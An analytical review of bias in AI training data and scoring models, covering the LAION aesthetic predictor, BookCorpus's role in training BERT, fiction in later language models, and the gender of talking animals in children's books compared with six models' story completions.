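Taylor and colleagues compared the captions of the 1.2 billion images that score at least 4.5 with those of the 625,000 that score at least 6.5. For each identity word, they calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the word and membership in the higher-scoring group. Captions that mention women appear in that group more often than expected by chance, and captions that mention men or LGBTQ+ people less often. Words for Hindus, Buddhists and Christians are also over-represented, while words for Jews and Muslims are under-represented. Images whose captions include words for Asian and African communities are more likely to score at least 6.5 than those with words for European, Caucasian or Latino ones.

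Some of these words may not refer to people. "African" can describe an elephant or a sunset, and "Hindu" can describe a temple. Taylor and colleagues also note that captions rarely mention that someone is white.

The cut-off of 6.5 magnifies small differences in average score. The sizes of LAION's subsets suggest that if one group's scores averaged a tenth of a point above the overall mean, with the same spread, its images would be nearly twice as likely to reach 6.5. They would be only about 20% more likely to reach 5, the cut-off used for Stable Diffusion. Taylor and colleagues chose 6.5 because researchers often use that subset to fine-tune generators and test training methods. Their result is relevant to that work, but it can't show how the predictor changed the balance of men and women in Stable Diffusion's data. Girrbach and colleagues found somewhat more men than women in LAION-400M.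 Running their gender classifier on LAION-5B images that scored just above and just below 5 would give a more direct answer.

The mix of websites also changes as the score rises. The 25 largest sources supply about 36% of the images scoring above 4.5, and many of them are shops, stock-photo agencies and web hosts. Above 6.5, the top 25 supply about 52% and include more sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt, Redbubble and 500px. Artists may title a picture "Portrait of a woman" where a shop would name the dress, so part of the PMI for "woman" could come from how people caption images on these sites.

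### Museum objects and paintings

To test the predictor without relying on web captions, Taylor and colleagues scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177, or about one in 1,400, reached 6.5. The table shows ten of the museum's departments.

| Department | Images | Median score | Images at 6.5 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 |
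| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.41 | 15 |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 13 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 49 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Medieval Art | 6,887 | 4.70 | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.30 | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor has an "imperial gaze", meaning that it scores art according to white, Western taste. The results for the Greek and Roman department are hard to reconcile with this, because its works are central to the Western tradition, yet it has the lowest median score and no image that passes. No image of medieval art, much of it European, passes either.

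The type of object explains these results better. The images that passed show 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours, 15 photographs, two drawings, one tempera painting and one piece of stained glass. Nearly all are flat pictures that can fill the frame. A museum's photograph of a vase or a statue looks more like a shop's product photograph, whatever culture the object comes from. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor's tendency to score flat, figurative art higher may be part of the reason.

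The zeros are also weaker evidence than they look, because so few images from any department pass. If images passed at the same rate as in Drawings and Prints, which is full of flat works, only about one would pass from the department for Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania, and about three each from the Egyptian and Islamic departments. A fairer test would compare flat works of different origins, such as Persian manuscript paintings, Chinese scrolls and European drawings.

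Japanese prints score well despite not being Western, and 55 of the 177 images are by Hokusai and Hiroshige, both known for landscapes. Taylor and colleagues attribute this to a long Western fascination with Japanese art. The prints may score well simply because they are flat, colourful landscapes. The raters were mostly Western photographers, who may well like both Japanese art and landscapes of this kind, so the museum scores can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

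The WikiArt dataset, from an online encyclopedia of art, allows a comparison among paintings. It has 81,444 works, mostly by Western artists from the 1850s to the 1950s. About 3% score 6.5 or higher, roughly 40 times the museum's rate.

| Genre or style | Share at 6.5 or above |
|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 11.7% |
| Portraits | 4.9% |
| Landscapes | 3.8% |
| Abstract paintings | 0% |
| Realism | 5.9% |
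| Impressionism | 4.9% |
| Cubism | 0.5% |
| Pop art | 0.1% |

Cityscapes may lead because of two French painters. Edouard Cortès has 208 of 214 works above the cut-off, and Antoine Blanchard has 168 of 170. If WikiArt classes all of these works as cityscapes, they make up 70% of the cityscapes above the cut-off, and without them the share of cityscapes above it drops to 3.9%, about the same as for landscapes.

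Taylor and colleagues suggest that the predictor would be better described as a measure of photorealism. "Attractive pictures of recognisable scenes" is a vaguer label but would fit the results better. The predictor does favour recognisable scenes over abstract ones, but Impressionist paintings have a slightly higher median score than Realist ones, and Japanese woodblock prints don't look like photographs. In the museum, photographs passed less often than European paintings.

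### Is it a male gaze?

Taylor and colleagues also say the predictor has a "male gaze". The term, from art and film criticism, describes images that present women for the pleasure of an assumed male viewer. They base this claim on the captions that mention women and on Schuhmann's role in choosing the model.

The caption result concerns the words in captions. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* later restated it as a finding that images of women score higher, which Taylor and colleagues did not measure. As Seshadri and colleagues showed for occupations, web captions often mention a woman's gender where they would leave out a man's. That alone would not raise the PMI, because it applies to low-scoring images too, but it would if captions from the artists' sites common among images scoring above 6.5 mention women's gender especially often.

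Even if images of women score higher, their pose could be the reason. Portraits score well in WikiArt, and Garcia and colleagues found that women in web images were posing twice as often as men. A predictor that gave higher scores to posed portraits of anyone would then score women higher overall. Comparing men and women in similar portraits would help test this, and the 14,112 portraits in WikiArt are a starting point.

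Images of women are also not the largest group among the highest-scoring images. In a small sample of images that scored at least 6.5, Taylor and colleagues found 11 of landscapes or nature, nine of cities and seven of people of any gender.

*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* reports a test in which researchers changed one facial feature at a time in 100 portraits. The predictor's score rose with blond hair, earrings and arched eyebrows, and fell with a moustache. The researchers saw no clear pattern, but all four results favor a more conventionally feminine look. The effects were modest. The strongest correlation, 0.37 for blond hair, explains about 14% of the variation in scores.

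*Bias at the End of the Score* reports a result closer to the idea of a male gaze. The researchers repeatedly adjusted the starting noise of image generators to raise a picture's score. When they used the LAION predictor, this increased sexual content more for female subjects than for male ones in one of the three generators they tried.

These results make it plausible that the predictor favours feminine-looking faces and, in some settings, sexualised pictures of women. There is much less evidence that this reflects specifically male taste. Schuhmann decided how to combine the datasets and which model to keep, but other people gave the ratings, and their gender is mostly unknown. As with the Danbooru votes, showing that men's taste was responsible would require separate ratings from men and women for the same pictures.

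### Changing one picture at a time

In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) edited individual pictures and scored each version to find which features raised the score. Comparing scores across a corpus of different images can't isolate the effect of one feature. Xu tested the LAION predictor and three newer scorers trained on people's choices between generated pictures (PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2).

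Xu edited 210 photographs of real faces to make the skin up to 15 points lighter or darker on a 100-point lightness scale, without changing the rest of the picture. The LAION predictor and PickScore tended to score the original highest and give lower scores to changes in either direction. Xu calls this a preference for fidelity. A preference for lighter or darker skin would have made the score rise in one direction.

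To test whether the penalty was specific to skin, Xu applied the same change to everything except the skin. The LAION predictor's penalty was about 0.81 times as large as it was for skin, and PickScore's was 1.22 times as large, but neither difference was statistically significant. Xu also shifted the colours of whole pictures and blurred them. Only the LAION predictor penalised all four kinds of change. PickScore gave higher scores to strongly blurred pictures, ImageReward clearly penalised only blur, and HPSv2 penalised nothing. Fidelity therefore explains two of the four scorers reasonably well, and Xu uses the term only for those two.

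The same test on 54 generated faces misleadingly showed the LAION predictor strongly favouring darker skin. On real faces, the imbalance was much smaller and favoured lighter skin. The generator may have changed lighting and other details along with skin tone. The other two studies' results therefore warrant caution, because both tested the predictor on generated or artificially edited people.

Xu's method cannot detect a fixed bonus that a scorer gives to a whole group. If a scorer added half a point to every picture of a woman, the original photograph and all its edited versions would get the same bonus, so comparing them would cancel it out. A fixed bonus for light-skinned people would also cancel out, since the method compares each person only with edited versions of themselves. The title's "not demographic preference" is therefore too broad, although Xu says in the text that the results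 concern only small changes in skin lightness and do not contradict findings about whole groups.

| Design | What it can detect | What it can miss or confuse |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring large collections, as Taylor and colleagues did | Which words, subjects and media pass a cut-off | Whether gender, pose, medium or website caused the difference |
| Editing real photographs, as Xu did | How the score responds to a small change | A fixed bonus or penalty for a whole group |
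| Comparing generated people, as in *Bias at the End of the Score* | Differences between groups as a whole | Differences in how the generator draws each group |

Xu treats the result as independent support for Taylor and colleagues' description of the predictor as a measure of photorealism. Fidelity and photorealism overlap, because a clumsy edit makes a photograph look less real. But Xu uses "fidelity" to mean closeness to the original picture, so an unaltered Impressionist painting has perfect fidelity without being photorealistic.

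### Current use and newer scorers

Little is known about how much current generators depend on the LAION predictor. Buschek and Thorp report that Midjourney, a commercial image generator, used the 600-million-image subset to fine-tune its model. Stability AI says only that it trained Stable Diffusion 3.5, released in 2024, on a mix of synthetic data and "filtered publicly available data". According to Taylor and colleagues, LAION had not released a replacement for the predictor by January 2026.

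The predictor's use as a grading tool is easier to trace. The image-quality library IQA-PyTorch includes it (*Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*), and the benchmarking library WIBE offers it as a metric. If a developer uses the predictor both to select training images and to grade the resulting generator, the generator will tend to score well, because the same raters' tastes influence both steps.

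The three newer scorers are reward models, which developers use not only to tune generators but also to choose among finished pictures. They learned from different raters, who answered different questions:

- PickScore learned from anonymous visitors to a website who typed a prompt and clicked whichever of two pictures they personally preferred.
- ImageReward learned from people whom a professional company supplied, most of them with university degrees according to Caldas Vianna. They rated how well pictures matched the prompt, how realistic they were and whether they were harmless, and then ranked them.
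- HPSv2 learned from people who ranked groups of pictures from several generators. Their instructions mentioned personal aesthetic appeal as well as quality and the match with the prompt.

The wording of the question seems to affect how people rank images. The *Attractive Faces* researchers asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. Half the faces were real photographs, but the participants believed all were AI-generated. Some ranked by image quality and others by aesthetic preference. Among the real faces, both groups tended to rank the ones they found more attractive higher, but the effect was stronger in the group ranking by aesthetic preference.

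The scorers show a similar difference. In edited portraits, the correlation between attractiveness and score was 0.64 for PickScore and 0.68 for HPSv2.1, a later version of HPSv2, but only 0.30 for ImageReward, whose raters were least encouraged to follow their own taste. The instructions could explain this gap, but so could ImageReward's different architecture, raters and training images.

This bias can change the apparent age and gender of the people a generator draws. After the researchers tuned generators to score highly on HPSv2.1 or PickScore, the faces became younger and more female. In another test, they asked the generator PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted its starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score. The faces' average attractiveness, estimated by a separate model on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87.

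Scorers push images in different directions. *Bias at the End of the Score* reports that raising the ImageReward score made more than 39% of female subjects look like men. Raising the score of CLIP, which learned from captions rather than ratings, did the same to more than 26%. Raters therefore can't be responsible for all of the bias in scorers built on models like CLIP. Their influence is clearer for attractiveness, because PickScore and HPSv2.1, both built on CLIP, favored attractive faces, while CLIP itself showed no comparable preference.

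Some developers have begun to choose raters for a particular taste. *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) quotes one developer who argues that large and varied data help with things that have a right answer, such as anatomy and legible text, but that mixing tastes produces a bland compromise. If one rater loves fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawings, a model tuned to their combined preferences may please neither. Taylor and colleagues also want to abandon the single universal score and propose that developers state which visual qualities or traditions a scorer favours.

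## BookCorpus: what self-published novels add to a language model

BookCorpus is a collection of about 7,000 self-published e-books that developers used to train some of the first modern language models. Its compilers took English books from one website if they were free and had more than 20,000 words, regardless of their ratings. Much of the collection is romance and fantasy. Researchers have since trained the same language model with and without such novels, which shows their effect more directly than counting what a dataset contains.

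### From free e-books to GPT and BERT

Zhu, Kiros and colleagues introduced BookCorpus in *Aligning Books and Movies* (2015), as part of a project that matched scenes in films to passages in the novels the films were based on. They needed a lot of prose to train a program that judges how similar two sentences are in meaning, and they got it from Smashwords, a website where authors publish their own e-books.

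In 2018, OpenAI used BookCorpus to train the first GPT. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues explain in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* that novels contain long stretches of continuous text, from which a model can learn to use information from much earlier in a passage. A model could not learn this from another dataset of similar size because its sentences were shuffled.

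In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) then combined 800 million words of BookCorpus with 2.5 billion words from the English Wikipedia. Novels made up about 24% of the training text for BERT, a Google model. Training picks 15% of the tokens at random, hides most of them and adjusts the model to predict the originals. In "She clenched her ___ and walked out", for instance, the words on both sides help to predict "jaw" or "fists". GPT uses only the words before the gap, which makes it better suited to writing. Developers mostly use BERT to classify text or find answers in it, so results for BERT may not carry over to a chatbot.

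### What the collection contains

Zhu and colleagues published only a few summary figures about BookCorpus. Bandy and Vincent later obtained the files and published a datasheet, a structured description of a dataset's origins and contents, in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021). They found that the 11,038 files contain only 7,185 different books. Of these, 2,930 appear more than once, often because the same book is in several genre folders, and six appear five times.

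| Genre | BookCorpus | All of Smashwords, April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 26.1% | 16.0% |
| Fantasy | 13.6% | 10.6% |
| Science fiction | 7.5% | 7.8% |
| New adult | 6.9% | 0.7% |
| Young adult | 6.8% | 4.6% |
| Vampires | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Adventure | 3.5% | 7.1% |
| Historical | 1.6% | 4.5% |

Bandy and Vincent conclude that BookCorpus over-represents romance. The gap of ten percentage points between romance's shares of BookCorpus and Smashwords exaggerates this, because the 16 genres they list cover all of BookCorpus but only about 78% of Smashwords, which probably also has a lot of non-fiction. Within those 16 genres, romance makes up about 21% of Smashwords books, so the gap shrinks to about five points. The Smashwords figures are also several years newer than BookCorpus and leave out adult erotica, which the site hides by default.

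Some of the romance in BookCorpus is explicit. *The Cop and the Girl from the Coffee Shop*, for example, has an adults-only warning, and its Smashwords tags include "alpha male" and "submissive female". Bandy and Vincent also searched the collection for a list of obscene words and found them in about 984,000 sentences, or 1.3% of the total. The list catches mild swearing as well as pornography and slurs, so the count doesn't show how much of the text is explicit.

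They also found a religious skew, but in a 2020 replica of BookCorpus rather than the original. The replica has 229 books about Islam and 154 about Christianity, whereas Smashwords as a whole has twice as many about Christianity as about Islam. These counts are based on each book's subject, which may have little to do with its author's beliefs.

BookCorpus has no record of its authors' gender, age or nationality. About 3,200 people wrote its 7,185 books, judging by the ratio of authors to free books on Smashwords. (Bandy and Vincent give 3,490, but their calculation uses 7,815 books, apparently by mistake.) The top 10% of authors of free books on the site wrote 59% of the words in those books, so a small minority may have written most of the text in BookCorpus. None of the authors agreed to have their work used as training data, and many of the books forbid redistribution.

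### Guessing the authors and readers from the genre

BookCorpus doesn't describe its authors, but its genres may offer clues about who they were. Romance is the largest genre, and about 95% of romance writers are women, according to Pacific Lutheran University (2013). Women also made up 91% of romance buyers in a 2011 survey that POV's *In Context* summarises, and 82% of romance readers in a 2017 survey from Romance Writers of America's *About the Romance Genre*, which put the readers' average age at 35 to 39. These figures describe romance in general and don't establish who wrote or read the romance novels in BookCorpus, though they might suggest that the books were mostly by women for women.

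That is an inference, because none of these figures come from Smashwords. People who download free e-books may differ from people who buy romance novels in shops. The figures are from about the right period, though, which matters because the market research firm Circana (2023) reports that romance's readership has changed drastically since 2020.

Romance writers did unusually well from e-books, which may help explain why Smashwords has so much romance. Held's *Romance Authors Thrive in the Self-Publishing Era* reports a survey by the journalism professor Christine Larson, which found that romance writers' median income rose by 73% between 2009 and 2014, while that of all authors fell by 42%. But writers who give their books away may not be typical of those whose income rose.

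Even if women did write 95% of the romance in BookCorpus, they could have written anywhere from 25% to 99% of the whole collection. Romance accounts for 26% of the files, so the overall share depends mostly on who wrote the rest.

### Men and women writing on Wattpad

Data from another self-publishing site, Wattpad, shows how unreliable it can be to infer an author's gender from genre. *Shirtless and Dangerous* (Fast, Vachovsky and Bernstein, 2016) studied 1.8 billion words of the site's amateur fiction, with gender labels from Wattpad for most of the writers. Men had written 52% of the labelled romance stories. Some of the labels may be wrong, but errors would have to be extremely common if the true share of women were 95%. The unpaid authors in BookCorpus might resemble Wattpad's amateurs more than they resemble professional romance novelists.

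Male pronouns were 1.24 times as common as female ones across all the stories. The ratio ranged from 0.97 in fantasy to 1.45 in fan fiction, and was 1.29 in romance. It was slightly higher in stories by women (1.25) than in stories by men (1.23).

Pronoun counts are an imperfect measure of representation, particularly in romance. When a heroine narrates, she is "I" and the man she loves is "he", so a novel about a woman can contain more male pronouns than female ones.

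Fast and colleagues also collected the verbs that followed "he" or "she" and the adjectives that described male or female characters. Paid workers sorted 2,000 common words into stereotypes, such as "violent" or "submissive". The researchers then compared how often each stereotype applied to male and female characters, after correcting for the larger number of male pronouns.

| More common for male characters | Times as common | More common for female characters | Times as common |
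|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2.02 | Weak | 1.73 |
| Arrogant | 1.30 | Submissive | 1.66 |
| Sexual | 1.22 | Childish | 1.54 |
| Active | 1.17 | Afraid | 1.46 |

Most of these patterns held in every genre, and men and women wrote them about equally. Across individual words, the correlation between the two groups' stereotypes was 0.98. When the researchers trained a program to guess an author's gender from the stereotypes in a story, it was right 53% of the time. Always guessing "man" might have done just as well, since men wrote about 54% of the labelled stories.

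This means that a better record of BookCorpus's authors wouldn't be enough to predict how their novels portray men and women. Men and women may still write different stories, because the program only had counts of stereotyped words. Counting words within sentences can't distinguish a frightened heroine who needs rescuing from one who goes on to lead a rebellion.

The stereotypes in a story were much more closely related to readers' ratings than to the author's gender. The same kind of program could tell with 88% accuracy whether a story's rating was above or below the median. Portraying men as sexual and arrogant best predicted a high rating, while portraying women as strong and men as domestic best predicted a low one. A developer who trained only on highly rated stories could therefore strengthen some stereotypes without changing the mix of male and female authors.

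### The same model with and without novels

In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) trained two versions of BERT to test what a model learns from novels, which neither a datasheet nor a count of stereotypes can show. The "Wiki Model" was trained on two billion words of Wikipedia. The "Full Model" had a quarter of that text replaced with novels from Smashwords, roughly the proportion in the original BERT. Both models had the same total amount of text, design and training settings.

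They then hid words in Wikipedia articles and novels that neither model had trained on:

| | Wiki Model | Full Model |
|---|---|---|
| Training text from Wikipedia | 2 billion words | 1.5 billion words |
| Training text from novels | None | 0.5 billion words |
| Correct guesses in Wikipedia | 65% | 63% |
| Correct guesses in novels | 54% | 66% |
| Typical probability of the right word in Wikipedia | 18% | 15% |
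| Typical probability of the right word in novels | 9% | 19% |

The last two rows give the geometric mean of the probabilities that each model assigned to the hidden words. They follow from the loss, the average of −log(probability), which is the usual measure of a language model's errors:

typical probability = e^(−loss)

For novels, the loss fell from 2.38 to 1.66, so the typical probability given to the correct word roughly doubled. Roland and So describe this as a gain of 1.03 bits per word, where one bit is a doubling.

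Replacing some of the Wikipedia text with novels made BERT much better at predicting novels and only slightly worse at predicting Wikipedia. The gain may be a slightly inflated measure of what BERT learned about fiction in general. Roland and So held back a random tenth of the novels for the test, and some of these may share a series or author with novels in the training data.

Even in Wikipedia articles, the Full Model was better than the Wiki Model at about thirty words. Many of them, such as "you", "she", "him", "know", "want", "say", "could" and "nothing", are common in conversation or in descriptions of people. It was worse at names, including "Michelle" and "Ronnie". Roland and So argue that novels taught the Full Model to keep track of people through a text. A simpler explanation for some of the thirty words is that Wikipedia rarely uses them, so the Wiki Model had fewer examples to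 learn from. The list also includes "scorer" and "£", which are hard to connect with novels. Roland and So trained only one model of each kind, and even two models trained on the same data would differ a little by chance.

BERT isn't normally used to generate text, but Roland and So did so by repeatedly hiding a random word in a sentence and having the model replace it. After hundreds of replacements, the sentences reflected the model's predictions. The Wiki Model produced statements about elections in British India, birds' nests, pop charts and ice hockey. About half of the Full Model's sentences contained dialogue, and another quarter described characters' thoughts or actions. One of them read: "because i blame you," i promised, "for dating people and killing the culprits."

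About three quarters of the Full Model's sentences resembled fiction, although novels made up only a quarter of its training text. Novels tend to have short sentences, and so more sentences per word, which can explain some of the difference. But even if Wikipedia's sentences were twice as long, novels would supply only 40% of the sentences. The generation method may also favour sentences made of common words, which are often found in dialogue. The sample is only fifty sentences, but the gap is too large to be due to chance alone.

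Finally, Roland and So looked for passages in unseen novels that the Full Model predicted much better than the Wiki Model did, and read the top passage from each of fifty authors. Every passage had more than one character, and nearly all had at least one man and one woman. Most came from a turning point in the story. In one, from Christina Tetreault's romance *The Courage to Love*, a man at a hospital bedside clenches his jaw, and the woman in the bed can tell he wants to argue. Roland and So conclude that BERT learned from fiction how characters interact and judge one another's intentions. But they don't compare these passages with randomly chosen ones. If men and women talk to each other on most pages of a popular novel, fifty random passages might look much the same.

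Despite these limits, comparing two trained models gives stronger evidence of the novels' effect than an audit of BookCorpus or a correlation like the one between LAION-400M and Stable Diffusion. The researchers changed only the training text, so large differences between the two models almost certainly come from that change.

However, the Full Model gained 500 million words of novels and lost 500 million words of Wikipedia, and either change could explain its trouble with names. A third model, trained on only the 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia, would help separate the two. A fourth, with forum posts in place of the novels, would show whether fiction in particular improves predictions of words like "you" or whether any informal writing would.

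Roland and So collected their novels in March 2021, so these also weren't the ones used to train the original BERT. A replica of BookCorpus from the year before, which Bandy and Vincent examined, was only 18% romance, so the new collection probably had less romance than the original BookCorpus, which had 26%.

Roland and So also did not test whether the novels made BERT more biased about gender. They could do this by giving both models sentences such as "The doctor said that ___ would call back" and comparing the probabilities each model assigns to "he" and "she".

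The novels seem to have mattered less for BERT's usual tasks. *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021) compares the original BERT with a version trained only on Wikipedia. The Wikipedia version scored lower on all eight benchmarks, but by 0.6 points or less on six. The larger gaps, of 3.4 and 3.6 points, were in judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether one statement follows from another. Even these gaps may not be due to the novels, because the researchers also changed some training settings.

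### Novels in later models

Later developers used much larger collections, with many more books by professional authors. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that Meta trained its first Llama model on Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books, and Books3, a collection of pirated e-books. Llama's training data included about 170,000 books, roughly a third of them fiction, by authors such as Margaret Atwood and Stephen King.

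Chakrabarty and Dhillon also report that Meta trained Llama 3, and Anthropic its Claude models, on books from the pirate library LibGen. They cite a count showing that LibGen holds about 746,000 works of fiction (28% of the total) and 1.9 million of non-fiction. More than 90% of the fiction dates from after 2000, and its leading publishers include HarperCollins and Penguin Random House. The judge in a copyright case against Anthropic noted that the company had obtained about five million books from LibGen and two million from another pirate library.

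These figures don't show how much fiction any current model trained on. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) notes that companies haven't disclosed their exact training data. The researchers got commercial models to reproduce long passages of books, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reproduce a few whole books, almost word for word. This shows that those passages were in the training data. But they mostly chose books that another model had memorised unusually well, so they can't estimate how many other books the training data included.

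Fiction is probably a small part of pretraining data. At about 1.3 tokens per word, BookCorpus would make up about 0.02% of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens. All the fiction in LibGen would make up about 1.5%, if those books are as long on average as the ones in BookCorpus. But as in the fan-art example, a small source can have a large effect on what a model produces for prompts that match it, and novels closely match requests to write a story.

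Novels can also have a large effect when developers add them later, through fine-tuning. Chakrabarty and Dhillon asked 28 trained writers and three language models to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in short excerpts. When the models had only a prompt, expert judges preferred the human writing in 82.7% of blind comparisons. After the researchers fine-tuned models on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI's writing in 62%. Part of the improvement may have come from weakening the chatbot style the models had acquired in post-training.

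### The stories that people request

Users also influence what kind of fiction models write. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, analysed 573,453 English conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024. The users had agreed to have their conversations published in exchange for free access. They requested fiction in about 34% of the conversations. Of those conversations, 49% included requests for fan fiction and 27% were sexually explicit.

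The researchers used a language model to classify the conversations and checked it against 300 they had labelled themselves. The model missed 15% of the fan fiction and 31% of the explicit conversations, and wrongly flagged fewer than it missed. Correcting for both kinds of error would raise the shares to about 54% for fan fiction and 33% for explicit conversations, although 300 conversations are too few for a precise correction.

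The most active 2% of users who asked for fiction produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. One of them began nearly the same story thousands of times, about a character from the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club!* who suddenly goes into labour. The share of conversations involving fiction fell from 34% to 7.1% when Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, which is a better guide to how many people wanted fiction but a worse one to what the model wrote.

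These users were probably not typical either. They didn't need an account, which may have attracted people who wanted to make explicit or prohibited requests. Gupta and colleagues have no information about the users' age or gender, so they can't tell whether men and women ask for different stories.

Many of the users had asked for the sexual content in the resulting stories, often in detail, so the stories alone are weak evidence that romance novels in the training data caused it. The median opening prompt for fiction was 103 words long, and prompts could specify the characters, the plot and the clothes. To find out how often a model adds sexual content without being asked, researchers would need prompts that leave the content open, such as "Write a story about two colleagues".

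Training data still affect the output when a prompt is detailed. One user asked for a scene in which two characters from the video game *Persona 4* turn out to be evil, and described their new personalities at length. GPT-4 set the scene in the food court where the game's heroes meet and brought in other members of their group by name. The user had not mentioned the food court or the other members, so the model must have learned about them from text about the game, perhaps including other people's fan fiction.

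## Talking-animal stories: children's books compared with model output

Many picture books for small children are about talking animals, and most of those animals are male. Several teams have counted the male and female characters in these books, so the ratio is well documented, unlike that in the novels in BookCorpus. Researchers can therefore compare the animals in stories that adults wrote for small children with the animals that language models produce.

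### Male and female animals in children's books

*Gender in Twentieth-Century Children's Books* (McCabe, Fairchild and colleagues, 2011) examined 5,618 books published in the United States between 1900 and 2000. It found 1.6 times as many male central characters as female ones, with the widest gap among animals. On average, male animals were central characters in more than 23% of each year's books and female animals in 7.5%, according to *From Peter Rabbit to Curious George*, Florida State University's summary of the study. By the 1990s, boys and girls appeared in nearly equal numbers, but male animals still outnumbered female ones by nearly two to one.

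McCabe and colleagues suspect that publishers used animals partly to avoid giving characters a gender, but most of the animals have one anyway. When a book leaves an animal's gender open, mothers reading aloud often call it "he".

Casey, Novick and Lourenco (2021), in *Sixty years of gender representation in children's books*, studied 3,280 books from 1960 to 2020, each with a single male or female protagonist. In fiction, human protagonists were about evenly split, but males outnumbered females 3.09 to 1 among non-human protagonists, which included some toys and vehicles.

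Male non-human protagonists outnumbered female ones by 4.19 to 1 in books by men (19% female) and by 2.27 to 1 in books by women (31% female). Women wrote about more girls than boys when the protagonist was human, but their animal protagonists were still mostly male.

For *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025), the literary scholar Melanie Walsh and journalists at The Pudding, an online magazine, read about 300 popular picture books and recorded the pronouns, titles such as "Mr." and family roles of more than 800 animals. They included every important animal in a book, not only the protagonist. Of these animals, 66.1% were male and 31.3% female. Birds, ducks and cats were more often female, while frogs, wolves and bears were more often male.

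They chose the books with the most ratings on Goodreads, so the review site's users, not children, determined which books counted as popular. In calculating their percentages, they also counted recurring characters, such as the Berenstain Bears, once for each book. Other samples give lower figures. In a count of picture books from 2017, reported in The Horn Book's *A Preponderance of Pink*, 14% of the animal protagonists were female, though some of the others may have had no stated gender.

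### The same story from people and from six models

Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, asked six language models to complete a story in up to three sentences. The story began "and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving". Other versions replaced the bear with a bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit, and the river with a farm, kitchen or store. They ran each combination of animal and place 50 times at each of three temperatures, or two for Claude, which gave 23,800 stories.

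The study used pronouns to measure the animals' gender. Since a story about a bear may also have a farmer in it, a program first worked out which pronouns referred to the animal. Stories that used "it" or "they" for the animal, or only repeated "the bear", counted as neutral or ungendered. The program agreed with human labels on 95% of 200 test stories. But a fifth of the test stories it labelled feminine were not, so the true number of female animals may be even lower than the study reports.

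The human data for comparison come from The Pudding, which had already given 1,327 people nearly the same task, using only the river. The last column below excludes the neutral and ungendered stories.

| | Neutral or ungendered | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine share of gendered stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
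| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| All six models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 5% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.9% | 13.4% | 25% |

The models made the animal male about as often as people did, but they made it female only a sixth as often. Part of this gap comes from comparing the models' stories in four settings with people's stories in one. In the models' river stories, 2.8% of the animals were female and 31.6% were male. The animal was therefore female in 8% of the river stories that gave it a gender, still far below the 25% for people.

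The setting otherwise had little effect. Finkley and colleagues thought a kitchen might suggest a female character, but only 1.8% of the kitchen stories had one, compared with 2.4% of the farm stories. Temperature also made little difference.

Cats were the main exception, accounting for 53% of the 513 stories with a female animal. All nine of Mistral's female animals were cats. The next table gives the feminine share of gendered stories for the four animals with enough published figures to calculate it.

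| Animal | People (river only) | Models (all settings) |
|---|---|---|
| Bear | 20% | 0.4% |
| Dog | 22% | 0.8% |
| Rabbit | 24% | 2% |
| Cat | 34% | 44% |

The animals are in the same order in both columns, but the models exaggerate the differences. When they gave a cat a gender, they chose "she" almost as often as "he", whereas only eight of the 3,400 stories about bears had a female bear. The small differences between bears, dogs and rabbits in the survey could be due to chance, since each animal had only about 200 respondents.

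Finkley and colleagues argue that a preference for neutral language makes gender bias worse, because female characters disappear while male ones remain. The differences between models don't fit this argument well. Olmo 3 used neutral language the most, but its gendered stories had the highest feminine share of any model, close to the human figure. GPT-5.1 used neutral language the least and produced hardly any female animals.

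The results for individual animals support the argument better. The models used neutral language most for birds (96%) and cats (82%), two of the animals that children's books most often make female. If the models had given cats a gender as often as people did, with the same split between "he" and "she", female animals would have appeared in about 4% of all the stories instead of 2.2%. Neutral language for cats therefore explains less than half of the shortage of female animals.

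### How much the models could have inherited

The books, the survey and the models are easier to compare if animals without a gender are left out of all of them.

| Source | Female share |
|---|---|
| Central animals in American children's books, 1900–2000 | about 25% |
| Non-human protagonists in children's fiction, 1960–2020 | 24% |
| Animals in about 300 popular picture books | 32% |
| People completing the river story | 25% |
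| Models completing the river story | 8% |
| Models, all four settings | 5% |

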